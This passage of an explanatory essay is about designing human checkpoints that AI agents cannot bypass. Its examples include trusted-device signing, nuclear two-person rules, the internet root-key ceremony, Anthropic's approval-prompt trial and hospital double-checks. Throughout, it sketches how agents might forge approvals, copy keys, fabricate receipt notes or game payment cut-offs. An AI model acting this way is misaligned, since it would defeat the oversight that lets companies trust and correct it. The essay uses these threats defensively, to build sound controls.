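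The difference matters most after something has gone wrong. Under the weak form, a worker who approved a false count can say that an agent signed it, and the company cannot disprove it. An honest worker whose key an agent had copied could not prove that the agent signed. Under the strong form, a valid signature means that a person operated the device. It may not have been the right person, since a worker can lend the device to a colleague. Only a fingerprint or face check at every approval would prevent that.

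### The Countersign prototype

Countersign is a working prototype by Breckenridge and colleagues that turns an ordinary Android phone or iPhone into a trusted device. Approval works as follows:

1. During setup, the app creates a signing key in the phone's secure hardware. The phone supplies evidence, traceable to Google or Apple, that a genuine copy of the app did this.
2. When an action needs approval, the service sends the phone a description of it.
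3. The app displays the description and, on Android, checks that no other app is covering it.
4. The person approves with a fingerprint or face. The sensor reports to the secure hardware and not to ordinary software, so an agent cannot imitate it.
5. The phone signs the exact text on the screen, and the service checks the signature before acting.

The core logic takes about 800 lines of code for the service and about 150 for each phone app, not counting screens and configuration. A company could therefore build something similar without a large project, though it would still have to maintain it.

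The main weakness of approving requests on a phone is that the approval screen depends on the phone's operating system. An attacker who controlled it could show the person one text and have the phone sign another. Android once had a feature that displayed and signed requests in secure hardware, which would have prevented this, but Google dropped it because few developers used it.

The protection is also weaker on iPhones. Apple's evidence does not show whether someone has removed the phone's built-in restrictions, and the app, rather than the hardware, confirms that a fingerprint or face is required. Countersign requests a new check of an Android phone at every approval, but this can miss an attack that happened after the phone last started. On an iPhone, Countersign can miss anything that happened after setup. The prototype cannot recover a lost key, so a person who loses the phone has to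 enrol again.

Even a perfect device would leave several problems unsolved. Breckenridge and colleagues do not consider whether people read what they approve, and say that their proof of approval is not evidence of "due attention". A worker could still approve every request without reading it. Breckenridge and colleagues also leave it to the service to decide which actions need approval and to notice when a series of approvals that look harmless individually is harmful together. Finally, they assume that agents cannot physically operate devices, which would no longer hold if an agent could use a robot to press the buttons.

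### Two-person control of nuclear weapons

A trusted device makes it hard for software to act alone, but a person can still easily do so. Two-person control addresses that risk by requiring separate acts by two people to complete an action. The best-known example is the handling of US nuclear weapons. According to the Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*, the aim is to ensure that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive.

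A U.S. Air Force instruction from 2013 requires units to mark out zones where at least two authorised people must be present for any task. Both must be certified under a programme that screens staff for reliability. In missile silos, the equipment also enforces the rule. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes launch controls with two keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed.

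These arrangements differ in how much the second person must do. In a zone where nobody may work alone, the second person has to notice a wrong act and object to it, so they provide little protection if they are bored or looking away. A launch requires the second person to deliberately turn a key, so it doesn't happen if they do nothing. A company that wants two people to control a large payment should require each of them to act instead of having one watch the other.

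Two people can still conspire, so the military adds other barriers. U.S. Air Force doctrine describes locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without an authorised code. A Department of Defense directive also bars people with Sigma 14 clearance from two-person teams with access to a weapon. That clearance covers information about how someone might detonate a weapon without authority, so the rule keeps the people who know most about defeating the locks away from the weapons. A purchasing company could apply the same idea by barring whoever maintains the payment software from approving payments.

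The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* lets staff break the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, but a war exercise does not count as an emergency. Writing the exception down in advance makes it harder for someone to invent an emergency later.

Nobody has set off a nuclear weapon without authorization, but guards, codes and weapon design also contributed to that record, so it is hard to say how much requiring a second person helped. There is better evidence that extra people do not guarantee a proper check. In 2007 a US bomber carried six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without anyone on board knowing they were armed, after several people in turn had failed to inspect them properly.

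### The signing ceremony for the internet's root keys

The internet's domain name system is a peaceful example of the same approach, and its operators publish almost everything about it. The system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the answers, and the chain of signatures starts from one root key. Anyone who stole that key could forge answers that computers around the world would accept.

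The key sits inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign data without revealing the key. They are in two secure facilities, in Virginia and California. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by a participant, explains that each site holds two ceremonies a year. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) gives the steps. (IANA is the part of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, that looks after the root.)

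1. A month or two beforehand, the company Verisign sends a file of the keys that need signatures for the next quarter. IANA staff confirm the file's fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, by phone or another separate route.
2. On the day, one person opens the safe with the signing equipment and another opens the safe with the officers' deposit boxes. Nobody may hold both combinations, and nobody may be alone in the safe room or the ceremony room.
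3. Each deposit box needs two keys, one from an outside "crypto officer" and one from the ceremony administrator. It contains a smartcard in a tamper-evident bag.
4. Three of the site's seven officers use their cards to activate the signing device.
5. Before signing, someone from Verisign whom the participants know reads out the file's fingerprint, in person or over a loudspeaker phone. Alternatively, software can trace the file back to the previous request.
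6. The device signs, staff switch it off, and the cards and equipment go back into the safes.

The officers come from the wider technical community and have no affiliation with ICANN or Verisign. Custody of the cards matters much more than secrecy, so IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) prints the PIN that all the cards share, 11223344. A person who knows the PIN still needs three cards, each kept in a locked box inside a safe, in a room that nobody can enter alone.

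Reading out the fingerprint serves the same purpose as the screen on a hardware wallet, because it ties the approval to one particular file. Doing this by phone probably provides weaker evidence than it did in 2022, since AI can now imitate a familiar voice. Having the representative attend in person avoids that problem.

Requiring any three of seven officers balances security against absence. Suppose each officer can attend with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that at least three can come is

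1 − (0.2⁷ + 7 × 0.8 × 0.2⁶ + 21 × 0.8² × 0.2⁵) ≈ 0.995.

If the rule named three particular officers, the chance would be only 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. In both cases a thief would need three cards.

#### Keeping a fast system running on a slow step

People sign only four times a year, but computers look up names constantly, so IANA signs in advance. Each ceremony takes place at least 33 days before the quarter it covers and produces nine sets of signatures, one for roughly every ten days. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, so the sets overlap, and a stolen signature would soon expire.

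The officers give a kind of standing approval with tight limits. They authorise particular keys for particular dates, and machines do the rest. A purchasing department cannot copy this directly, because a dock worker cannot count filters that haven't arrived. But a company could put an expiry date on its own standing approvals, so that a person has to renew them.

The buffer proved useful in February 2020, when a faulty safe mechanism stopped a ceremony in California (IANA, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). Repairs delayed the ceremony by four days, according to a later presentation by IANA (2020), and no lookups failed as a result.

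The pandemic was a harder test because it kept all the officers away at once, so the calculation based on independent absences no longer applied. Murphy (2020) reported in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* that in the worst case parts of the internet could have stopped working that July. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) describes a solution in which seven people would attend in person. The officers passed what they held to different ICANN staff members and took part remotely. The ceremony would produce nine months of signatures instead of three.

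That kept the system running, but for one ceremony everyone who physically controlled the cards worked for the organisation the officers are meant to keep in check. ICANN compensated by streaming the event and spreading the items among several employees. A company should expect similar pressure on its checkpoint and decide in advance who may stand in for an absent reviewer.

#### The record it leaves

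IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) lists a four-and-a-half-hour slot for the ceremony on 12 November 2026, with the next day kept free as a backup. The published record includes the annotated script, recordings from three cameras and the signing computer's logs. The timestamps on the four signing logs span only 14 minutes. Getting the equipment out, checking it and putting it back took most of the afternoon.

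The logs also show that the participants signed fallback versions of the next stage of a root key change, so that IANA could postpone or reverse the change without an emergency meeting. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* records that a new root key took over on 11 October 2026, the second replacement since signing began in 2010. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, reported in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that ICANN said the switch went to plan but was looking into reports of problems with some systems.

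No one is known to have stolen or misused the root key. As with nuclear weapons, it is hard to say which layer of security is responsible, or how often anyone tried. Still, the ceremony is good evidence that a slow, physical checkpoint can support a very fast automated system for 16 years. It suits a step that happens four times a year and affects everyone on the internet, but it would be impractical for a company to open two safes for each of 50 deliveries a week.

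### Delays in trading and payments

Financial rules often impose a wait without requiring anyone's approval to continue. US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless the day's trading is nearly over. At 20%, they close for the day. The pause gives traders time to find out what is happening and correct faulty orders. Trading then resumes whether or not anyone has done so.

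The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, including on 16 March, when the index still finished 12% down. This does not show that the pause failed, since it was never meant to prevent a justified fall, but it is hard to know how the market would have behaved without it.

A predictable pause can backfire. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing fully after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the scheme. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the market closed. Agents could respond to a known limit in a similar way, for example by submitting invoices just before a daily cut-off.

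Banks use delays that are closer to the purchasing example. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay may last only as long as the bank needs to contact the customer or others, such as the police.

Banks in Singapore wait at least 12 hours before activating a new digital token, the phone software customers use to approve payments. If a fraudster tries to register a token in a customer's name, the customer has time to see the notification and call the bank. The same wait would protect a loading dock against someone who tried to register a false counting device.

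### A specification for the dock count

The dock count needs less ceremony than the root key, but it can borrow from all of these designs. The company's version might look like this:

| Part of the step | Specification |
|---|---|
| Who acts | Any one of three enrolled dock workers, none of whom orders goods or maintains the payment software |
| Evidence | The opened cartons, with the filters taken out and counted |
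| Device | An Android phone that the company uses only for counts, with no agent on it and an app that works like Countersign |
| What the worker approves | The delivery number, part number and count, on one screen, with a fingerprint |
| What releases the money | A valid signature on a count that matches the order and the invoice |
| If no count arrives | The payment stays on hold, and the system alerts a manager after two days |
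| New or replacement phones | Two people enrol the phone in person, and it starts working after 24 hours |
| Record | The signed count, the worker's name, the time and a photograph of the goods, in storage that agents can read but not change |

The worker enters the count instead of confirming a number from the invoice. Software can sometimes imitate taps on a touchscreen, but typing the count there is acceptable because the final screen shows the complete text and only a fingerprint can approve it. An Android phone is preferable to an iPhone because the payment system can check more of the phone's security. Restarting the phone every morning shortens the time an attack could go unnoticed.

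Each delivery number can release money only once. Otherwise, an agent could submit a second invoice with the old count attached. Breckenridge and colleagues let whoever builds the service decide how to handle repeated use of the same approval.

If an agent could change the supplier's bank details, an accurate count of 200 filters could still release $6,000 to the wrong account. A finance employee therefore approves every change to those details on a separate device, after calling the supplier on a number already on file. For payments above $20,000, the same employee also approves the payee and the amount, so these payments require separate acts by two people, based on different evidence.

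All of this depends on the agents not controlling the payment system. They may submit orders and invoices to it, but they have no administrator access and cannot change its rules or its list of enrolled phones. The bank should also refuse payment instructions from any other system.

If only 160 filters arrive, an agent can ask the supplier for a corrected invoice or for the missing 40, but it cannot change the figure the worker signed. If the other 40 arrive the following week, they get a new delivery number, and somebody opens those cartons too.

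## Getting the reviewer to catch errors

A signed approval from a trusted device shows that a person agreed to a payment, but not that they checked anything first. The protection a checkpoint gives the company depends on its catch rate, the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops. That rate appears to be very low for ordinary approval prompts.

### Anthropic's trial of approval prompts

The best direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports a trial of the company's coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study would measure. Each tester worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its approval prompts. Partway through the session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real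 one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the dangerous command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, which reviews each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed.

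| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these reviewers to the automated check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, which lifts the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If their mistakes had been independent of the software's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the software allowed, but they refused six. Commands that got past the software also tended to get past people, perhaps because they looked less alarming. A company therefore cannot assume that human reviewers will catch their usual share of the commands its automated check misses.

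Testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's refusal rate stayed flat. Shorter sessions would help only a little, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer looking after a company's live database might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so it is hard to say how far the 13.6% is from the rate in ordinary work.

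Anthropic also sells the product that contains the automated check, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) finds the main conclusion convincing. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he agrees that constant prompts wear people out, but points out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claim that the check protects agents from hostile instructions hidden in what they read.

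Anthropic also doesn't report how often its check blocked harmless commands, and software that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this trial. It says the check refused something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, but some of those refusals may have been mistakes.

Data from real use are consistent with the trial. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the trial's because users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and because a model graded the harm. In a separate pilot, the testing company Apollo Research ran artificial attacks against the automated check, whose miss rate fell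 from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users reject only 3% of approval prompts, and some switch the prompts off altogether. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

A low rejection rate does not prove inattention, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. A user who rejects a plan may also have wanted something else rather than found an error. Still, the difference in rejection rates between plans and commands suggests that people are willing to disagree with an agent when they have an opinion. A plan usually arrives before the work begins and describes a goal the user already has in mind, while an approval prompt interrupts them with one technical step, and they may not know how to tell if it is wrong.

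This is a reason for the purchasing company to show the manager a monthly buying plan instead of hundreds of separate orders. The manager probably knows whether the company needs 2,400 filters next quarter, but has no view on order number 187.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. This is consistent with the trial, which tested a single dangerous prompt in a stream of routine ones, but the trial gives no evidence that people do better with rare, important decisions. Hospitals have studied deliberate human checks of that kind for much longer.

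### A second nurse to check the medicine

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double-check, each nurse compares the medicine with the doctor's order without hearing what the other found. In a "primed" check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for example by naming the drug and the dose while holding up the syringe.

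A randomised trial published in March 2026 tested the independent version with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. They worked in pairs through two-hour simulations in which researchers had planted errors. Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently found 77.7%. If the two nurses' mistakes had been unrelated, a pair should have found about 89%:

1 − (1 − 0.663)² ≈ 0.886.

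As in Anthropic's trial, the second layer added less than its own catch rate would suggest. Some errors were probably hard for both nurses to see. The trial also showed signs of social loafing, where people put in less effort when they share a task.

The benefit of double-checking depended on experience. Among nurses with at least five years' experience, the catch rate rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% with an independent double-check. Among less experienced nurses, it was 73.0% alone and 67.0% with a double-check, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Double-checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. Nurses probably expect errors in a simulation, so these rates may be higher than on a ward.

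On real wards, independent checks are rare. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses do or don't follow the double-checking rule. It cites observations that nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% independently. Almost all the rest were primed, and the primed checks did not significantly reduce errors. An earlier review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little evidence that two checkers are better than one.

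At the Sydney hospital behind the 1% figure, a second check was optional for some medicines. When nurses chose to ask for one, there were 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 when they did not. Nurses who ask for a second check may differ from those who don't, so the check may not explain the gap. But a nurse who asks for help with a particular dose probably has a doubt about it, which gives the colleague something to look for.

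According to Zhao and colleagues, nurses skip checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded medication rooms, or because no second nurse is free. Junior nurses sometimes hesitate to ask a senior colleague for fear of annoying them or seeming to question their expertise.

Training cannot make up for a shortage of reviewers. After a Malaysian neonatal unit introduced lectures, posters and a standard procedure for giving medicines, the share of drug calculations that a second nurse checked fell from 79.3% to 4.7%, mainly because nurses could not find a free colleague or did not want to interrupt one. A US children's hospital had more success with infusion pumps, which deliver medicine at a set rate. Staff added a two-person check of the pump's settings to a pause the team already took before each procedure. The share of cases with a check rose from zero to 90%, and the checkers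 caught four programming errors before the medicine reached a patient.

A company that adds a second approver for large payments should schedule review time for both people and hide the first person's decision from the second until both have finished.

### The pause before surgery

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008, with three parts for use before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. *The surgical time-out* describes the first part, in which two health professionals independently confirm the patient's name, the procedure, the site of surgery and the consent form. In the second part, the whole team stops and confirms the details again. This pause closely resembles a hold point, because cutting into the wrong knee is irreversible and the team can check the patient first.

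The two best-known studies disagree about how much the checklist helps. A 2009 study of eight hospitals in eight countries found that after they introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. A 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, covering more than 200,000 operations, found almost no change. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

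Both studies compared outcomes before and after the checklist, so other changes in the hospitals could have affected either result. The Ontario hospitals already had lower death rates, which left less room for improvement. The way hospitals introduced the checklist may matter more. The eight hospitals in the first study had local teams who trained staff to use it, whereas Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. When hospitals have to report compliance, staff can tick the boxes without much discussion. The Ontario figures are also consistent with a modest reduction in deaths.

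Newer publications have not settled the disagreement. *Safety of surgery* (2024) assessed the quality of meta-analyses on the checklist but found only three suitable for assessment. Shrestha and Medhasi (2026), in *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, cite studies in which mortality fell by half. *Implementation of Surgical Safety Checklists in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2025) describes the evidence of benefit as consistent, which is hard to reconcile with the Ontario findings. It adds that compliance doesn't always prevent errors.

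*Best Practices for Surgical Safety in Orthopaedics* (2025) describes an audit of 965 orthopaedic patients. After a training programme, use of the checklist rose from 7.9% to 96.9%. Early complications fell only from 8.5% to 7.6% and deaths from 1.9% to 1.6%, and both changes could easily be due to chance. With at most 18 deaths, the audit could not have detected a moderate benefit. Similarly, a company could raise the completion rate of a checkpoint from 8% to 97% and still not know whether the checkpoint worked.

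According to the same review, surgeons and anaesthetists may resist letting a nurse lead the checklist. A dock worker could face similar resistance if the purchasing manager treated every short count as an obstruction.

### Why attention fails

Reviewers miss errors partly because errors are rare. In experiments that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If one delivery in 200 is short and 50 arrive each week, a dock worker will see a shortage about once every four weeks. By then, the worker expects another correct delivery.

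Repetition makes this worse. Someone who approves a harmless prompt without reading it saves a few seconds, and nothing discourages them from doing it again. After 50 prompts, pressing "approve" may be more of a habit than a decision, so even people who started out careful can end up rubber-stamping.

Trust in the machine has a similar effect. An agent that has matched 500 invoices correctly has earned some confidence, and a manager who rechecked every line would usually be wasting time. But reviewers get very little practice at disagreeing with a reliable agent, and they may not notice their own decline. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole reports MIT Sloan researcher Renée Richardson Gosline's view that most people are worse at recognising errors than they think.

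A neat report in a familiar format can also discourage checking, because it looks as if someone has already verified it. At a loading dock, for example, an agent could produce a correctly formatted goods-received note for a delivery that nobody had opened.

### Two military cases from 2026

In two cases from the US war with Iran, people acted, or nearly acted, on false information when machines helped people produce recommendations faster. The causes of the first are still disputed, and the account of the second relies on anonymous sources.

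#### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed it to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame.

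US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, with help from software that generated hundreds of sets of strike coordinates, Military Times reported. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer for each because many people worked in parallel and US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had reviewed targets before the war began.

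Most accounts agree that the military's information was out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, says an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

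The accounts differ on the role of AI. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that the Maven Smart System, the military's targeting software, had recommended the school as a target. They said some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

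Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives the opposing view, saying that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude, which worked with Maven, does not directly create targets. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, Maven's maker, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

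The public evidence doesn't settle the question. By 23 October the Pentagon had not published its findings, and Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that leaders had held off for months on ordering a standard intelligence review of what went wrong.

The explanations are partly compatible. A person can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on a recommendation, and a wrong database entry can mislead both people and software. If the entry was the main cause, more time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check other sources. Checking the recommendation against the same database would have shown them the same wrong entry, but Semafor says satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information showed a school at the site.

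US targeting rules include an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. It remains unclear whether anyone used it for this site. The pace of the campaign may have made people less likely to use it, but nobody has shown that publicly.

Central Command later tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This check could be useful if the software compares each target with recent images, but if it only rereads the same database, it will probably repeat the same errors faster.

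#### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the second case, officials did catch the error, but only after the operation had begun. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what four people told CNN. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

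Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One source said the episode "almost started a war".

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions, and Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account therefore lacks official confirmation, and the sources may have had their own reasons for describing the episode as they did.

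If the account is accurate, the report's familiar format helped hide how weak it was, and people found the error by going back to the evidence behind it, which they could have done before sending aircraft. Similarly, a purchasing company can require a manager to see the dock count before approving a payment, or have the manager look for it only after something seems wrong.

Minab adds a requirement, because a separate source can be out of date. A stock record from last month doesn't come from the purchasing agents, but it doesn't include the cartons that arrived today.

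### Ways to help reviewers find errors

#### Planted errors

A company can put harmless test errors into real work and see whether the reviewer finds them. Airport security systems do this by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. At the dock, a supervisor could remove ten filters from one delivery a week before the count. A worker who normally sees about one shortage every four weeks would then see about five.

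The worker must not be able to predict which deliveries are tests, so the supervisor should vary the day, the supplier and the number of missing filters. The payment system has to hold the payment for a test delivery until someone has corrected the count. The worker should hear the result while they still remember what they did.

Planted errors are a good way to measure a catch rate, and both Anthropic's trial and the 2026 trial with nurses used them. It is less certain how much they help people catch real errors, especially if the planted ones are easier to spot. If every test delivery were missing ten filters, workers would get good at noticing a missing layer in a carton but might still miss a wrong part number.

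#### Highlighted passages

Software can direct a reviewer's attention by marking doubtful parts of a document. Stackpole describes an experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture in which participants used AI to write summaries of company profiles. For some of them, a tool highlighted the AI's text in purple where it matched the prompt and other available information, and in orange where it might be untrue. Below the answer, the tool showed in blue the material from the prompt that the AI had left out.

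Some participants saw all three kinds of highlighting, some saw two and others saw none. Those who saw two kinds checked the text more carefully for errors and omissions than those who saw none, without taking much longer. Gosline and her colleagues judged this the best balance between accuracy and speed. Participants who benefited from the highlighting were no more likely to say it had made them more accurate, so a company should not rely on reviewers' opinions to decide whether such a tool works.

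Highlighting could also mislead people. If a tool marks the supplier's address in orange, the manager may check the address and skip the unmarked bank details. The risk is greatest when the tool misses the same kinds of errors as the agent. In Anthropic's trial, a tool that highlighted only the commands the automated check had blocked would have drawn no attention to the other 116.

#### Forced waits

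Some designs make people think before they can accept an answer. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, list several, including making people wait several seconds for the AI's answer and having the AI give only a second opinion, after the person has decided. They warn that too much friction, or the wrong kind, can frustrate people, and that people can get used to the friction. A wait may also do harm where time is short, as it can be in a hospital.

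Most of the evidence comes from experiments with one person and one AI system. La Rosa and Beretta doubt that the results carry over directly to organisations where many people and systems work together. Asking a manager to write down a fair price for the filters before seeing the agent's offer would probably help more than a delay alone, because the manager has their own figure to compare with the offer.

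#### Fewer interruptions

Some hospitals have nurses wear marked sleeveless vests, called tabards, to discourage interruptions while they give out medicines. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (2025) reports that tabards reduced interruptions but did not consistently reduce medication errors. A quiet corner for the reviewer at the loading dock is probably still worth having, but it would be a mistake to count it as a control.

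#### Evidence that does not come from the agent

The most promising remedy is probably to combine independent evidence, such as the dock count, with a screen that hides the agents' figure until the worker has finished. The hospital evidence supports this, because primed double-checks had no clear benefit while independent ones helped experienced nurses.

Hiding the figure means the worker has to produce a number rather than look for a rare error. A bored worker can still guess, especially if the supplier has printed "200" on the carton. The company could ask for a separate count of each carton, or sometimes have a second worker recount the goods without seeing the first worker's count.

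### Measuring a reviewer's work

Records of completed checks are weak evidence of how well people did them. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a hospital simulation with planted errors and hazards, participants typically found or avoided six of the eight problems but completed only one of the seven steps in a double-check. The reverse can also happen, when staff tick every box without looking.

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared hospital records of checklist use with video from the operating room. A company could do the same on a small scale by watching video of a few counts each month, as long as the workers know about the cameras.

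No single measure is enough, because each can look good for the wrong reason.

| Measure | A warning sign at the dock | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | A worker signs for 200 filters after 30 seconds | A slow count may only mean that the worker was distracted |
| Rejection rate | A worker has not reported a shortage for six months | There may have been no shortages |
| Planted errors found | A worker misses three of the last ten | The tests may be easier than real errors |
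| False alarms | Suppliers often prove that a "short" delivery was complete | A worker who never reports a shortage has no false alarms |
| Blind recounts | The second count often differs from the first | Both workers may miscount in the same way |
| Errors found later | A stocktake finds fewer filters than the records show | Theft or damage may have happened after delivery |
| Errors that only the person caught | A worker finds nothing that the carton scale missed | Such cases are rare, so the figure needs many deliveries |

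The rejection rate is the easiest of these measures to collect and probably the easiest to misread. If 2% of invoices contain an error, a manager who rejects 2% of all invoices may have caught every error or none. Rewarding reviewers for rejections would make the rate useless, because they could raise it by rejecting correct invoices.

Approval logs can reveal that a reviewer has stopped reading. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that financial firms make testable claims about each agent, including how much it does without people. If a firm claims that a person approves an agent's important actions, but the logs show that the person accepts them reflexively, the claim fails. This standard is useful because it requires the firm to look at what its reviewers do as well as what its policy requires.

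Planted errors give the most direct estimate of the catch rate, but a small company will have to wait for a reliable figure. With one test a week, it would have 52 results after a year. If the workers found 47 of the 52 shortages, their measured catch rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The company could get a reliable figure sooner by running more tests, but this would mean more recounts and delayed payments.

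The results are more useful if the company also records when each test took place. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands about three times as often at the start of a session as after 50 prompts. The overall average of 13.6% does not show this decline. If dock workers find most planted shortages in the morning but miss them late on Friday, the company can move deliveries to another day or bring in a second worker for that shift.

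## Working out what the checkpoint costs and what it is worth

A dock count costs wages, delays payments and limits how much the company can gain from faster agents. Suppose an order takes 44 hours, of which 40 are office work and 4 are the dock count. The cartons spend most of those 4 hours waiting for a free worker. Agents that are 100 times as fast finish the office work in 24 minutes, but the count still takes 4 hours. The order now takes 4.4 hours, so it is only 10 times as fast.

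### The limit on speed

If agents did the office work instantly, the order would still take 4 hours, so no agent can make it more than 11 times as fast. The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If a fraction p of the original time becomes N times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

times as fast. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the same reasoning to work that people share with AI agents, where the human part is the fraction that does not speed up. In the purchasing example, p is 40/44, or about 0.91.

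| Speed of the office work | Order time with a 4-hour count | Overall gain | Order time with a 2-hour count | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | 8 hours | 5.5 times | 6 hours | 7.3 times |
| 100 times as fast | 4.4 hours | 10 times | 2.4 hours | 18 times |
| 1,000 times as fast | 4.04 hours | 10.9 times | 2.04 hours | 21.6 times |
| Instant | 4 hours | 11 times | 2 hours | 22 times |

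Once agents are 100 times as fast, another tenfold improvement saves about 22 minutes per order, while halving the time at the dock saves two hours. This is also why Luuk's simulated delays slowed the most intelligent agents by the largest proportion.

The 44 hours don't include shipping, though. If the supplier takes three days to deliver, an order with fast agents takes 76.4 hours, and removing the count would save only about 5% of that. Amdahl's law also describes one order at a time. Agents can work on many orders at once, and a company with faster agents may well order more often. It then has to consider how many deliveries the dock staff can count.

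### When deliveries queue

In a larger warehouse, one worker might count 6 deliveries an hour, or one every ten minutes on average. If 4 arrive per hour, the worker has time to spare, yet each delivery spends half an hour at the dock on average. If 5.5 arrive per hour, the average rises to two hours.

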